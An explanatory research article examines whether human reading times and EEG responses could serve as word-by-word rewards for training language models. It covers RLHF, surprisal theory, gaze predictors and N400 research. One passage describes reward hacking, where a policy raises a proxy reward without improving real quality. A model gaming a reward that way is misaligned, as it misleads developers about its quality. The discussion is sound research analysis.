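# Reading times and brain responses as word-by-word rewards for language models

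## What is the proposal, and what do the signals record?

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a probability distribution over all possible pieces. Late in training, developers commonly adjust the model using human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Each judgement covers a whole answer. Some researchers propose adding measurements recorded while people read, such as how long the eyes rest on each word or how strongly the brain's electrical activity responds to it. Readers produce these signals at almost every word, so in principle the signals could provide feedback on every word the model writes. Most published experiments use eye movements and open models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

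### Training on preferences

Researchers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

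Seen as a rule for choosing the next token, the model is a policy, which is why the symbol is $\pi$.

The standard way to train a policy on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs (one prompt, two answers, and a person's choice between them) to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with an answer and outputs one number. In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose method became the model for later work, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

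The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50 per cent. If the gap is 2, the chance that they choose the higher-scored option is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect these probabilities, so the score has no natural zero.

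A policy that chases this score without restraint can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

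A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Implementations usually compute this penalty for each token, so every token already gets a number, but it measures only distance from that model, not quality.

### One score for 300 tokens

Suppose the policy writes an answer of 300 tokens. In the simplest learning algorithm, REINFORCE, the update has the following form, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out:

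$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{300}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the score and $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average score of answers to that prompt. The bracket in front of the sum is a single number. If it is +0.5, the update pushes up the probability of all 300 tokens with the same weight, including the three that give a wrong date. If the wrong date lowers the score and the bracket is −0.5, the update pushes down the probability of the 297 harmless tokens along with the date. This partly averages out because harmless tokens appear in both good and bad answers, but it takes many answers. Working out which tokens made an answer good or bad is called the credit assignment problem.

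Giving a whole answer a single score is a bigger problem for longer answers. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) calls equal credit for every token "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories". Answers of around 500 tokens are at the short end of Zhang's range. Solutions to hard competition mathematics run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, and a model working as an agent, with tools and many turns, can use several hundred thousand. Some algorithms also train an extra network to estimate the answer's final score at each token, though researchers still dispute how good those estimates are. So for a 300-token answer, a single score mostly makes learning slow and wasteful. A dense reward, meaning a reward at every token, could reduce that waste if the rewards were accurate.

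### Surprisal

Many things affect how a reader responds to a word. The one that theories of reading lean on most is how unexpected the word is, and surprisal puts a number on that. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it:

$$s(w_t)=-\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals.

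The formula does not specify whose probabilities to use. Surprisal theory holds that reading time equals a fixed amount plus a constant amount of time for each bit of surprisal, calculated from the reader's own expectations. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) explains that because nobody can observe those expectations, researchers substitute the probabilities of a trained language model and hope that the two are close. Any value given for human surprisal is therefore an estimate.

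This matters for the proposal because a policy already has its own surprisal for every token it writes. If reading times were just a noisy copy of that number, recording them would add no information. They can add information only if readers' expectations differ from the model's, or if other things also slow readers down.

### What the instruments record

An eye-tracker is a camera system that follows where the eye points. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, for example, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) sampled the position of one eye 1,000 times a second while a rest held the reader's chin and forehead still. During reading, the eyes alternate between pauses, called fixations, and jumps, called saccades. Many words get one fixation, some get several and some get none, as *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*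 (2025) describes. Most saccades go forward. A jump back to earlier text is called a regression, and readers make more regressions when the text is harder.

Software then assigns each fixation to a word and adds up the durations. First-pass reading time, which many papers call gaze duration, is the time the eyes spend on a word before leaving it for the first time. Total reading time adds every later visit. If a reader looks at a word for 210 milliseconds, moves on, and later comes back to it for 150, the first-pass reading time is 210 milliseconds and the total reading time is 360. A third measure, go-past time, runs from when the eyes first enter a word until they move on to its right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words that the word prompts. Researchers must also decide how to count skipped words; *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading*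 (2026) gives them a time of zero when it averages.

Self-paced reading needs only a keyboard. The text starts out hidden, and the participant presses a button to uncover each word in turn, as *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* describes. The time between presses is the reading time of the word on view. In a stricter variant, the Maze task, the participant has to pick the true next word over a distractor at every step. Both methods record one time per word. Because participants move left to right and can't skip words or reread naturally, first-pass and total reading time are the same.

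Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. Researchers take the stretch of signal that follows each word and average over many words and readers, because the response to any one word is small compared with the brain's ongoing activity. In the averaged signal, the N400 is a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *An ERP study on multiplication and its relationship to phonological processing* gives the textbook example, in which the N400 is larger when "I take my coffee with" ends in "salt" than when it ends in "sugar". The P600 is a positive shift that begins around 500 milliseconds and peaks around 600. Researchers link it to reanalysing a sentence or to integrating a word into it. Both shifts are strongest towards the centre and back of the head, according to *The role of animacy in language production*.

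EEG experiments often show words one at a time at a fixed pace, whereas people reading a chatbot's answer move their eyes across the text at their own pace. Researchers can record EEG and eye movements together and align the voltage with each fixation, as *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* does, but then the responses to neighbouring words overlap.

### Gaze predictors

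Recording readers during training is awkward because the policy produces new answers at every round, and somebody would have to read them all. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which feeds recorded user behaviour to a reward model, lists this as a limitation. Most studies therefore use a gaze predictor, a model that estimates reading measures from text alone. Researchers train it once on recordings of people reading, then run it on the policy's answers.

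In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict how long people spend reading each word. Their main source was a set of recordings from 360 people reading 30 newspaper articles. For each occurrence of a word, they averaged the total reading time across readers, and they trained the model to output that average. The training data contained 78,881 words in all. On articles not used in training, the model's estimate of the mean time per word was off by 15 milliseconds, against a true mean of 193. On a separate collection of short passages, it was off by 16 milliseconds, against a true mean of 200.

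Those errors of about 8 per cent are for averages over a whole text, where mistakes on single words partly cancel out. A dense reward requires accurate predictions for each word. Säuberli and colleagues tested their predictor of first-pass reading time word by word, and it accounted for 35.5 per cent of the variance. A regression model that used only the length and frequency of each word reached 31.4 per cent, so the predictor mostly captured the fact that long and rare words take longer to read.

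However accurate a gaze predictor becomes, its output still depends only on the text. That output can reflect general patterns from the people whose eye movements were used for training, but it doesn't include anyone's reaction to this particular answer.

### The case for the signals

Proponents start from how little information a preference label contains. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* that a reward model receives only the person's choice between two answers, with no record of how the person read them. That choice carries at most one bit, while reading the answers produces hundreds of graded measurements. For example, a reader's eyes may stay on a word for 180, 240 or 400 milliseconds. *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm* reports that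 the N400, a brain response, is also graded and scales with how probable the word was.

Readers also produce these signals just by reading, without deliberately rating anything. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, contrast this with explicit feedback, which is expensive to collect and on which annotators often disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) makes a similar case for training robots with EEG, since brain responses arrive continuously, with little delay and without interrupting the task. The response it uses follows a perceived error, though, and is not the N400.

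The signals suit credit assignment, which means working out how much each word contributed to the reward, because every word has a measured or predicted value. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) expect gaze to help identify the parts of an answer that drive people's judgements, and so to save training steps. Their gaze predictors add negligible computation because they have at most 125 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the policy.

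This is a reasonable case for trying the signals, though Lopez-Cardona and colleagues go too far when they write that eye-tracking, unlike explicit feedback, does not suffer from human biases. An involuntary signal is hard to fake, but it still depends on who is reading. People with weaker command of a language read more slowly and skip fewer words, so the same sentence produces different measurements from different readers.

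### Three ways to use one signal

The proposals differ in where the signal enters training, which determines what could go wrong. The false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" illustrates this. In this example, each word is one token, and the first row of the table gives the time readers spend on each. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Sydney |
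| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading time (ms) | 120 | 230 | 110 | 240 | 100 | 200 |
| Signal as value: −1 per second of reading | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Signal as weight: shares of a score of −2 | −0.24 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

When the signal serves as value, the reward is the processing signal itself or its negative. The second row uses the negative of reading time, so the policy gets more reward for words that people read faster. No preference judgement is involved. Suppose the policy instead ends the sentence with "Canberra", a longer and rarer name that takes readers 300 milliseconds. The true ending earns −0.30 and the false one −0.20, so training favours the false one. The closest existing method, by Säuberli and colleagues, steers the model's output during generation without changing its weights. At each step, it takes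 the eight best candidate continuations, predicts the first-pass reading time of each, and adds that time, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the candidate's log-probability. A negative factor favours text that people read quickly, and a positive factor favours text they read slowly.

With the signal as weight, a score comes from elsewhere and the signal only divides it among the tokens:

$$r_t=w_t\,R,\qquad \sum_t w_t=1$$

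Suppose a reward model has correctly classified the sentence as false and scored it −2. The third row divides that score among the words in proportion to reading time. This use is safer than the first because the total is right whatever the weights are. But "Australia" gets a larger share of the penalty than "Sydney", the only wrong word. Galliamov and colleagues divide rewards in this general way, using predicted total reading times.

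When the signal is used as an input, the reward model receives the six reading times as extra features alongside the text. By training on preference pairs, it can learn whether long reading times go with answers people reject, and it can learn to ignore the times if they don't help predict preferences. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues introduced this use under the name GazeReward and report better predictions of people's choices, and Lee and colleagues build on it. It has no row in the table because the model still outputs one score for the sentence, not a reward per token. Even if that score is more accurate, this use doesn't improve credit assignment.

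*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) resembles this proposal but has a different goal. It fine-tunes a language model so that its surprisals predict reading times more closely. The reward is the accuracy of that prediction on texts people have already read, regardless of whether they read them quickly or slowly. This training can make a model better at predicting reading times without improving the text it writes.

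### Three tests for a reward

A sound reward must be higher for better text. Reading time makes this hard to achieve, because readers slow down both for clumsy phrases and for exact but unusual words. Researchers have not settled on whether longer reading times should raise or lower the reward. A longer look lowers a word's reward when Säuberli and colleagues set a negative weight, but raises it when Galliamov and colleagues divide a positive score among the words.

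The reward also has to be assigned to the right token, which is hard because the signals don't line up neatly with single words. A difficult word often slows the reader on the words after it, an effect psychologists call spillover. Readers also take in text they are not looking at. According to the work Lee and colleagues draw on, people reading left to right take in some 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point of fixation and only 3 or 4 to the left, so part of the time spent on one word may go to processing the next. In EEG, a reader who spends about 200 milliseconds on each word has usually moved on by the time the N400 peaks. Finally, people read words while models write tokens, so a word's reading time has to be split among its tokens. Säuberli and colleagues divide it equally, which is a convention and not based on any measurement of the reader.

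The last requirement is that the signal stays informative once a model optimises it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem. Nobody can compute the true reward, so training maximises a proxy, and a policy may learn to raise the proxy without raising the true reward. The KL penalty is meant to limit this, but some recent training runs omit it. Evidence that reading times track quality in ordinary prose would therefore not be enough, since optimisation pushes a policy towards unusual text. Säuberli and colleagues saw a mild form of this without any training. When they moved the weight on predicted reading time beyond 3 in either direction, the model tended to repeat itself.

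A gaze predictor makes this test harder to pass. The reward can change whenever the output of a network of about 125 million parameters changes, whereas a reward based on recorded gaze changes only if people read the text differently.

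## What do reading times measure?

How long people look at a word depends most on its length, frequency and predictability. None of these requires data from readers, since length and frequency can be counted and a language model already computes predictability. Researchers have found little else that affects the time the eyes spend on a word before moving forward to the next one, but a good deal more that affects rereading.

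### Surprisal theory

Predictability affects reading time separately from a word's length and frequency. Smith and Levy (2013) show this with two sentence openings in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*. When asked to continue "The children went outside to", more than nine in ten people begin with "play", but almost nobody does after "My brother came inside to". People read "play" faster after the first opening.

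Surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, treats the delay as the cost of revising one's beliefs. Part-way through a sentence, a reader entertains many interpretations, some more probable than others. The next word eliminates some of them and raises the probability of the rest. Levy equated the effort of processing the word with the size of that revision, and he measured it with the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty uses to compare two models. Let $T$ stand for a complete interpretation, including all the words of the sentence. When the word $w_t$ arrives, every $T$ without that word in that place drops to zero, and the probability of every other $T$ goes up by the same factor, $1/p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$. The divergence then reduces to the word's surprisal:

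$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T\mid w_{\le t})\,\|\,P(T\mid w_{<t})\big)=\sum_T P(T\mid w_{\le t})\log_2\frac{P(T\mid w_{\le t})}{P(T\mid w_{<t})}=-\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

For example, suppose someone reads "The nurse noticed the patient" and thinks there is a 1/4 chance that "the patient" is the subject of a new clause. If it is, they think there is a 1/4 chance that the next word is "was". If no other interpretation allows "was", the word has a probability of 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits.

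This is why the theory predicts that each extra bit of surprisal makes a word harder by the same amount. The theory also implies a less well supported claim, which Smith and Levy call a "causal bottleneck": grammar, meaning and general knowledge can make a word harder only by making it less probable. Two words with the same surprisal should therefore be equally hard to fit into their sentences, whatever made them improbable.

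The main rival account says that prediction merely gives readers a head start. In the simplest version, the reader guesses the next word. A right guess costs a baseline time $t_0$, and a wrong one costs a fixed extra time $t_{\text{wrong}}$ for recovery. If the reader guesses a word as often as it really occurs in that context, the average reading time is

$$t_0+(1-p)\,t_{\text{wrong}}$$

which is a straight line in the probability $p$ and not in its logarithm. The two accounts disagree most about improbable words. A guesser almost always fails on a word with a probability of 0.001 and almost always fails on one with 0.0001, so the two should take practically the same time. On a logarithmic scale they are 3.3 bits apart. The review *Prediction in reading* gives another comparison: if the effect is logarithmic, the step from 0.05 to 0.1 should matter as much as the step from 0.5 to 1.

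Smith and Levy also offer a reason the logarithm might appear even if nothing in the brain calculates one. Suppose people process a word in fragments, the way a listener starts work on "can-" before hearing the "-dy" of "candy". The word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each given what came before, while its processing time is the sum of the times for the fragments. A logarithm turns products into sums. If the fragments are small enough, the total time is roughly logarithmic in the word's probability, almost regardless of how the time for a single fragment depends on that fragment's probability.

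### What a bit costs

Smith and Levy tested how reading time varies with a word's probability, using two large collections of word-by-word reading times. They estimated probabilities with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the last few using counts of word sequences, and fitted a curve without assuming its shape. The curve was logarithmic from nearly certain words down to one-in-a-million words, with a slope of 3.75 milliseconds per bit. In the eye-tracking data, which came from the Dundee corpus of English texts, readers also slowed by about as much on the following word.

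Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, extended the test beyond English. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read twelve encyclopedia-style articles, whose content translators had kept the same across languages. The researchers fitted a regression model that predicts first-pass reading time from the length and frequency of a word and of the two words before it. They then added the surprisals of those three words. With surprisals from a multilingual language model, the predictions for unseen data improved in all eleven languages. Each additional bit of surprisal was associated with 2 to 4 milliseconds more reading time on the word itself and up to 2 milliseconds more on the next word. Models that allowed a nonlinear relationship between surprisal and reading time predicted no better than linear ones.

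These effects are small. A word with a probability of 1/64 has 5 more bits of surprisal than a word with a probability of 1/2, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to fixations that last around 200. Surprisal also improves prediction only slightly. Adding it to a regression model raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts the data, by 0.012 to 0.040 per word. For a linear model with normally distributed errors, that corresponds to roughly 2 to 8 per cent of the variance that word length and frequency had left unexplained.

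Word length and frequency explain far more of the variance in reading times than surprisal does. In the test by Säuberli and colleagues, they explained almost a third of it on their own. If the data were comparable, surprisal would add roughly two to five percentage points. The exact shares vary with the texts and with whether researchers first average over readers, which removes a lot of noise, so these figures shouldn't be treated as constants across experiments. But the gap is large enough that a reward based on raw reading times would depend mostly on how long and how rare the words are.

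Wilcox and colleagues also tested contextual entropy, the average surprisal a reader should expect from a word before seeing it. Substituting entropy for surprisal usually made predictions of reading times worse, but adding it to surprisal improved them slightly in data pooled across all the languages. Their explanation is that readers decide partly in advance how long to spend on a word. This is a problem for judging a model's choice of token by how long people look at it, because part of that time would have been the same for any other token in that place.

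*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* is the largest test of the curve's shape, covering six English collections with 2.2 million data points from eye-tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task. Its regression used a flexible neural network, so that a word could affect reading at any delay and in any functional form. If the guessing account were right, reading times would barely change once a word's probability fell below about 2 per cent. In these data they kept rising, and overall a straight line in surprisal fitted better than gentler or steeper curves. A steeper curve fitted better in one self-paced data set and with surprisals from two of the larger language models, but those two models also predicted reading times less well.

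The first claim of surprisal theory looks sound, because the best evidence for a straight line in probability hasn't held up. That evidence came from *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021), a large self-paced reading study with carefully controlled sentences. When the six-collection team reanalysed its data with probabilities from a language model, the logarithm fitted better. *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear* (Buggy and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the experiment with eye-tracking and also found a logarithmic effect. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, the step from a probability of 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 7 to 13 milliseconds to reading time.

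### Larger models are worse stand-ins for readers

All these tests use a language model's expectations in place of the reader's. For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, and researchers expected this to continue. It stopped with large transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In the six-collection study, the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times clearly better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and is better at predicting text. A 2023 paper by Oh and Schuler examined the same reversal, which is now usually named after them.

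The likely reason is that large models predict some words much better than human readers do. Wilcox and colleagues point out that their multilingual model had trained on several human lifetimes' worth of text. A model trained on that much text, and large enough to memorise it, can predict names, dates and rare technical terms that an ordinary reader doesn't expect. After "The capital of Australia is", a large model gives "Canberra" a very high probability, while many people expect "Sydney". The model's surprisal is then too low on the words that slow people down. GPT-3's training data may also have included the test texts, since all of them are online.

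Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 still finds this pattern. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* compares 32 language models with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters on recordings of 638 readers. It measures the models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so lower perplexity means better prediction of text. For every ten points of additional perplexity, a model's correlation with total reading time across sentences was about 0.06 higher. In *Where Patients Slow Down*, Ivchenko, Qazi and Nasir had 23 adults without medical training read French health texts and tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between surprisal and early reading measures was highest, at about 0.26, for the smallest GPT-2 models and weakened with size.

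A second result from the 638-reader study helps to explain the first. When the researchers compared the original and simplified versions of the same sentence, the weaker models' advantage shrank by more than half for total reading time and disappeared for the rate of regressions. The two versions share most of their names and topic words, so comparing them holds the subject constant. We would expect this to reduce the weaker models' advantage if large models go wrong mainly by drawing on more knowledge of the subject than the reader has.

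*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) cites recent work in which larger models predict reading data better, contrary to the general finding. The paper also compares models' predictions with the words people write when asked to continue a text. Larger models came closer to human answers in meaning, but even the best ones gave those answers too little probability. Size may make a model better at guessing what people would say next and worse at estimating how long an unexpected word will delay a reader.

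This partly supports the proposal. A large policy's surprisal poorly matches the reader's, so reading times contain information that the policy's probabilities lack. But a language model with 70 million parameters supplies much of that information with very little compute and no eye-tracker. The information also largely reflects what readers don't know. A reader who slows down at "Canberra" has learned something, so the slowdown doesn't mean the sentence is worse.

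### Garden paths and rereading

Surprisal theory faces a harder test in its bottleneck claim, which researchers usually study with garden-path sentences. These lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. In "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation", most people first take the file to be the thing the suspect showed, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "deserves". Inserting "that" before "the file" prevents this misreading without changing the rest of the sentence.

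Under surprisal theory, "deserves" is hard in the first version only because it is improbable there. Earlier experiments had found delays far larger than language models predicted, but most of them used self-paced reading, where the time before a single button press includes recognising the word, fitting it into the sentence and recovering from a mistake. The mismatch could also have been due to the particular language models used. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* to address both problems.

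The researchers recorded 424 native English speakers at four American universities and kept the data from 368, after excluding people who blinked too often or did badly on comprehension questions. Each participant read 52 difficult or matching control sentences, mixed with 40 ordinary ones from news, magazines and fiction. The researchers compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, older recurrent networks, models that build explicit grammatical structures, and models that forget part of the context to imitate human memory.

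For every set, the researchers used only the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, allowing for word length, frequency and position. They then applied that rate to the garden-path sentences and their controls. If surprisal fully explains the difficulty of garden-path sentences, the same rate should predict their reading times too.

They also sorted the recordings by where the reader looked after first looking at the word. Forward reading time counts only the cases where the reader moved on to the right. When the reader made a regression instead, the researchers measured go-past time, which includes rereading. Each entry in the table is the difference between the ambiguous sentence and its control, averaged over three kinds of garden path.

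| | Readers, at the disambiguating word | Closest prediction from surprisal | Readers, at the next word | Closest prediction from surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward reading time | +17 ms | +12 ms | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Go-past time after a regression | +313 ms | +29 ms | +584 ms | +29 ms |

In forward reading, surprisal predicts roughly the right size of effect, except for one kind of garden path, where the delay at the next word was 33 milliseconds and the prediction was 11. The estimates are also rough, even with this many readers; the interval around the 17-millisecond estimate runs from 6 to 27. In the other two rows, the measured and predicted effects don't overlap. Readers went back about twice as often as in the control sentences, and when they did, the extra time was 11 to 20 times what any of the models predicted.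 Even the first look at the word, before the eyes turned back, was 51 milliseconds longer, compared with a prediction of 6.

The same split appears in sentences that are difficult but not misleading. People find "the bus driver who the kids followed" harder than "the bus driver who followed the kids". At "the" before "kids", regressions increased by 109 per cent, while the best prediction was 36 per cent. At "kids", they increased by 154 per cent, compared with a prediction of 24 per cent.

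Timkey and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a better language model would close the gap. Larger models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects and so did worse, in line with the size finding above. Limiting the models' memory didn't help, and neither did adding explicit grammar, whether a model could hold one analysis of the sentence at a time or a thousand. Closing the gap would also require implausibly high surprisals. Even at an optimistic 12.4 milliseconds per bit, "deserves" and words like it would need about 34 bits more surprisal in the misleading sentence than in the control to produce the low end of the observed rereading. The model with that rate gave no word in the experiment a surprisal above 25 bits.

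A nonlinear relationship between surprisal and reading time doesn't explain the garden-path delays either. The researchers matched the critical words in garden-path sentences with words from ordinary sentences that had the same surprisal. For words between 12 and 15 bits, go-past time after a regression averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. Any rule that converts surprisal alone into time, however steep, would predict the same time for both, so the difference is direct evidence against the bottleneck.

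Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction and the building of sentence structure are separate sources of difficulty. Difficulty in building structure appears only sometimes, when the reader fails to fit a word into the sentence and looks back at earlier text. The researchers leave open whether surprisal reflects only the effort of recognising a word or also the effort of integrating it when integration succeeds. An earlier experiment that recorded EEG and eye movements simultaneously is consistent with their conclusion. Anomalous words at the end of a sentence produced an N400 whether or not the reader looked back, but a large P600 only when the reader did.

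Reading times can reflect more than surprisal, and how much more depends on the measure. First-pass reading time, which Säuberli and colleagues use to steer text, comes mostly from cases where the reader moves on to the right. After accounting for word length and frequency, it contains little that a well-chosen small language model couldn't supply. Total reading time, which Galliamov and colleagues use to divide rewards, includes rereading, so it can reflect failures of integration that no language model's probabilities capture.

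That extra information is real but narrow. A reward for less rereading would favour "showed that the file deserves" over "showed the file deserves", as would most editors. But the version without "that", though misleading at first, is grammatical and makes the same statement. Readers reread it because of its structure, so the rereading doesn't indicate whether the file deserves investigation. A gaze predictor might fail to predict even this rereading, because such sentences are rare in the newspaper articles researchers use to train these predictors.

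### Reading ease in ordinary prose

Researchers design laboratory sentences to exaggerate structural difficulty. The study of 638 readers shows which properties of a text matter in prose that was not designed to be hard to parse. It used 30 articles from the *Guardian*, each in its original form and in a version simplified by experienced language teachers. The readers included 360 native speakers of English and 278 non-native speakers. Half the paragraphs each person read were original and half were simplified, and an average of 106 people read each version of each paragraph.

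People read the simplified versions faster. Total reading time fell by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 milliseconds for non-native speakers. The gain varied a great deal between passages, which let the researchers test methods of scoring readability. Across passages, they correlated the drop in a method's difficulty score from the original to the simplified version with the change in eye movements. Both versions of a passage cover the same subject, so a method's result doesn't depend on whether it rates an article on monetary policy as harder than one on football.

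The researchers tested twenty methods this way. These included six large language models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial systems that American schools use, and traditional formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease, which combine word and sentence length. The language models were asked to assign each text a school grade from 1 to 12, and asking for a score from 1 to 100 gave similar results. Nearly all the methods predicted reading ease poorly, and many of the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The newer methods did no better than the old formulas. Average word length, word frequency, entropy and surprisal matched or beat the best of these methods in most comparisons, and surprisal tended to do best. The surprisals in the main analysis came from a model with 70 million parameters. The ranking was much the same for native and non-native speakers,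 and for people who were reading to find the answer to a question.

A large language model that grades answers evidently can't predict how easily people will read them, at least when researchers simply ask it. Reading times therefore do measure something that such a grader misses, which strengthens one argument for the proposal. But the result weakens another argument, because averaging a very small model's surprisals predicts reading ease better than any of the 20 methods that people built for the purpose.

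The study also tested measures of structural difficulty, such as the distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. In most cases these had no significant correlation with the eye movements, whereas surprisal did predict the rate of regressions. These results can be reconciled with the garden-path experiment if integration rarely fails in edited news text. A failure that adds a second or more of rereading would then barely affect the average over a passage of a hundred words. A model's unedited answers may cause more such failures than *Guardian* articles do, but neither experiment included model answers.

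Eye movements can be interpreted in several ways because interest in the subject, familiarity with it, emotional words and a reader's habits all affect them, as the researchers acknowledge. Each version had about a hundred readers, so the researchers could average out much of this variation. A reward computed from one person's reading of one answer would still include it.

Easier reading also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. In several studies of adult native speakers, including work on the same *Guardian* articles, simplifying texts made reading faster and substantially easier but left scores on comprehension questions almost unchanged.

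## What does the N400 measure?

A reading time combines everything that delays someone at a word. EEG records the brain's response as it unfolds, so in principle it could separate a word that is merely unexpected from one that is hard to fit into the sentence. More than forty years after the discovery of the N400, researchers still dispute whether it reflects how unexpected a word is while the P600 reflects how hard the word is to fit in.

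### Sugar, dog and coffee

Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard first reported the N400 in 1980, after showing people sentences with senseless endings, such as "He takes his coffee with cream and dog". Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues explain in *Strong Prediction* that every word produces an N400 and only its size varies, although it at first looked like a reaction to nonsense. In 1984 Kutas and Hillyard reported that the N400 is smaller for words with a higher cloze probability, the share of people who supply a given word when asked to complete the sentence.

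An unlikely word produces about the same N400 whether or not readers strongly expected a different word. In "The bill was due at the end of the hour", nearly everyone expects "month", but "hour" produces about the same N400 as an equally unlikely word in a sentence that suggests no particular word. Surprisal has the same property, since it depends only on the probability of the word that appeared.

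A second result from 1984 is harder to explain by surprisal. After "He liked lemon and sugar in his", people expect "tea". "Coffee" and "dog" are both unexpected there, but "coffee" produces a smaller N400. Many later experiments have found the same reduction for words related in meaning to the expected one.

### Four accounts of one word

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, discuss an example that separates the theories well. It comes from a 2019 German experiment by Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker. The second sentence is always "Before long, he opened the menu", and the first is one of these:

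- John entered the restaurant.
- John left the restaurant.
- John entered the apartment.

Opening a menu makes sense only after the first version, but "menu" is related to "restaurant" in both, even though John has just walked out in the second.

On the prediction account, context activates features of likely words before they appear, and the N400 reflects the activation still needed when the word arrives. Its size should therefore increase with surprisal. "Menu" is improbable after both the second and third openings, so it should produce a larger N400 after either of them than after the first.

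In Retrieval–Integration theory, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory. Retrieval is easier when the word is expected, but also when it is associated with earlier words, even if it makes no sense in the sentence. "Restaurant" should therefore make "menu" easier to retrieve even when John is leaving the restaurant. The P600 reflects the next step, in which the reader integrates the retrieved meaning into their understanding of the whole text.

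An older account holds that the N400 itself reflects that step. It predicts the same pattern as the prediction account here, because both odd versions are hard to make sense of. The two accounts differ on words that are unexpected but sensible, because such words should be hard to predict but easy to integrate.

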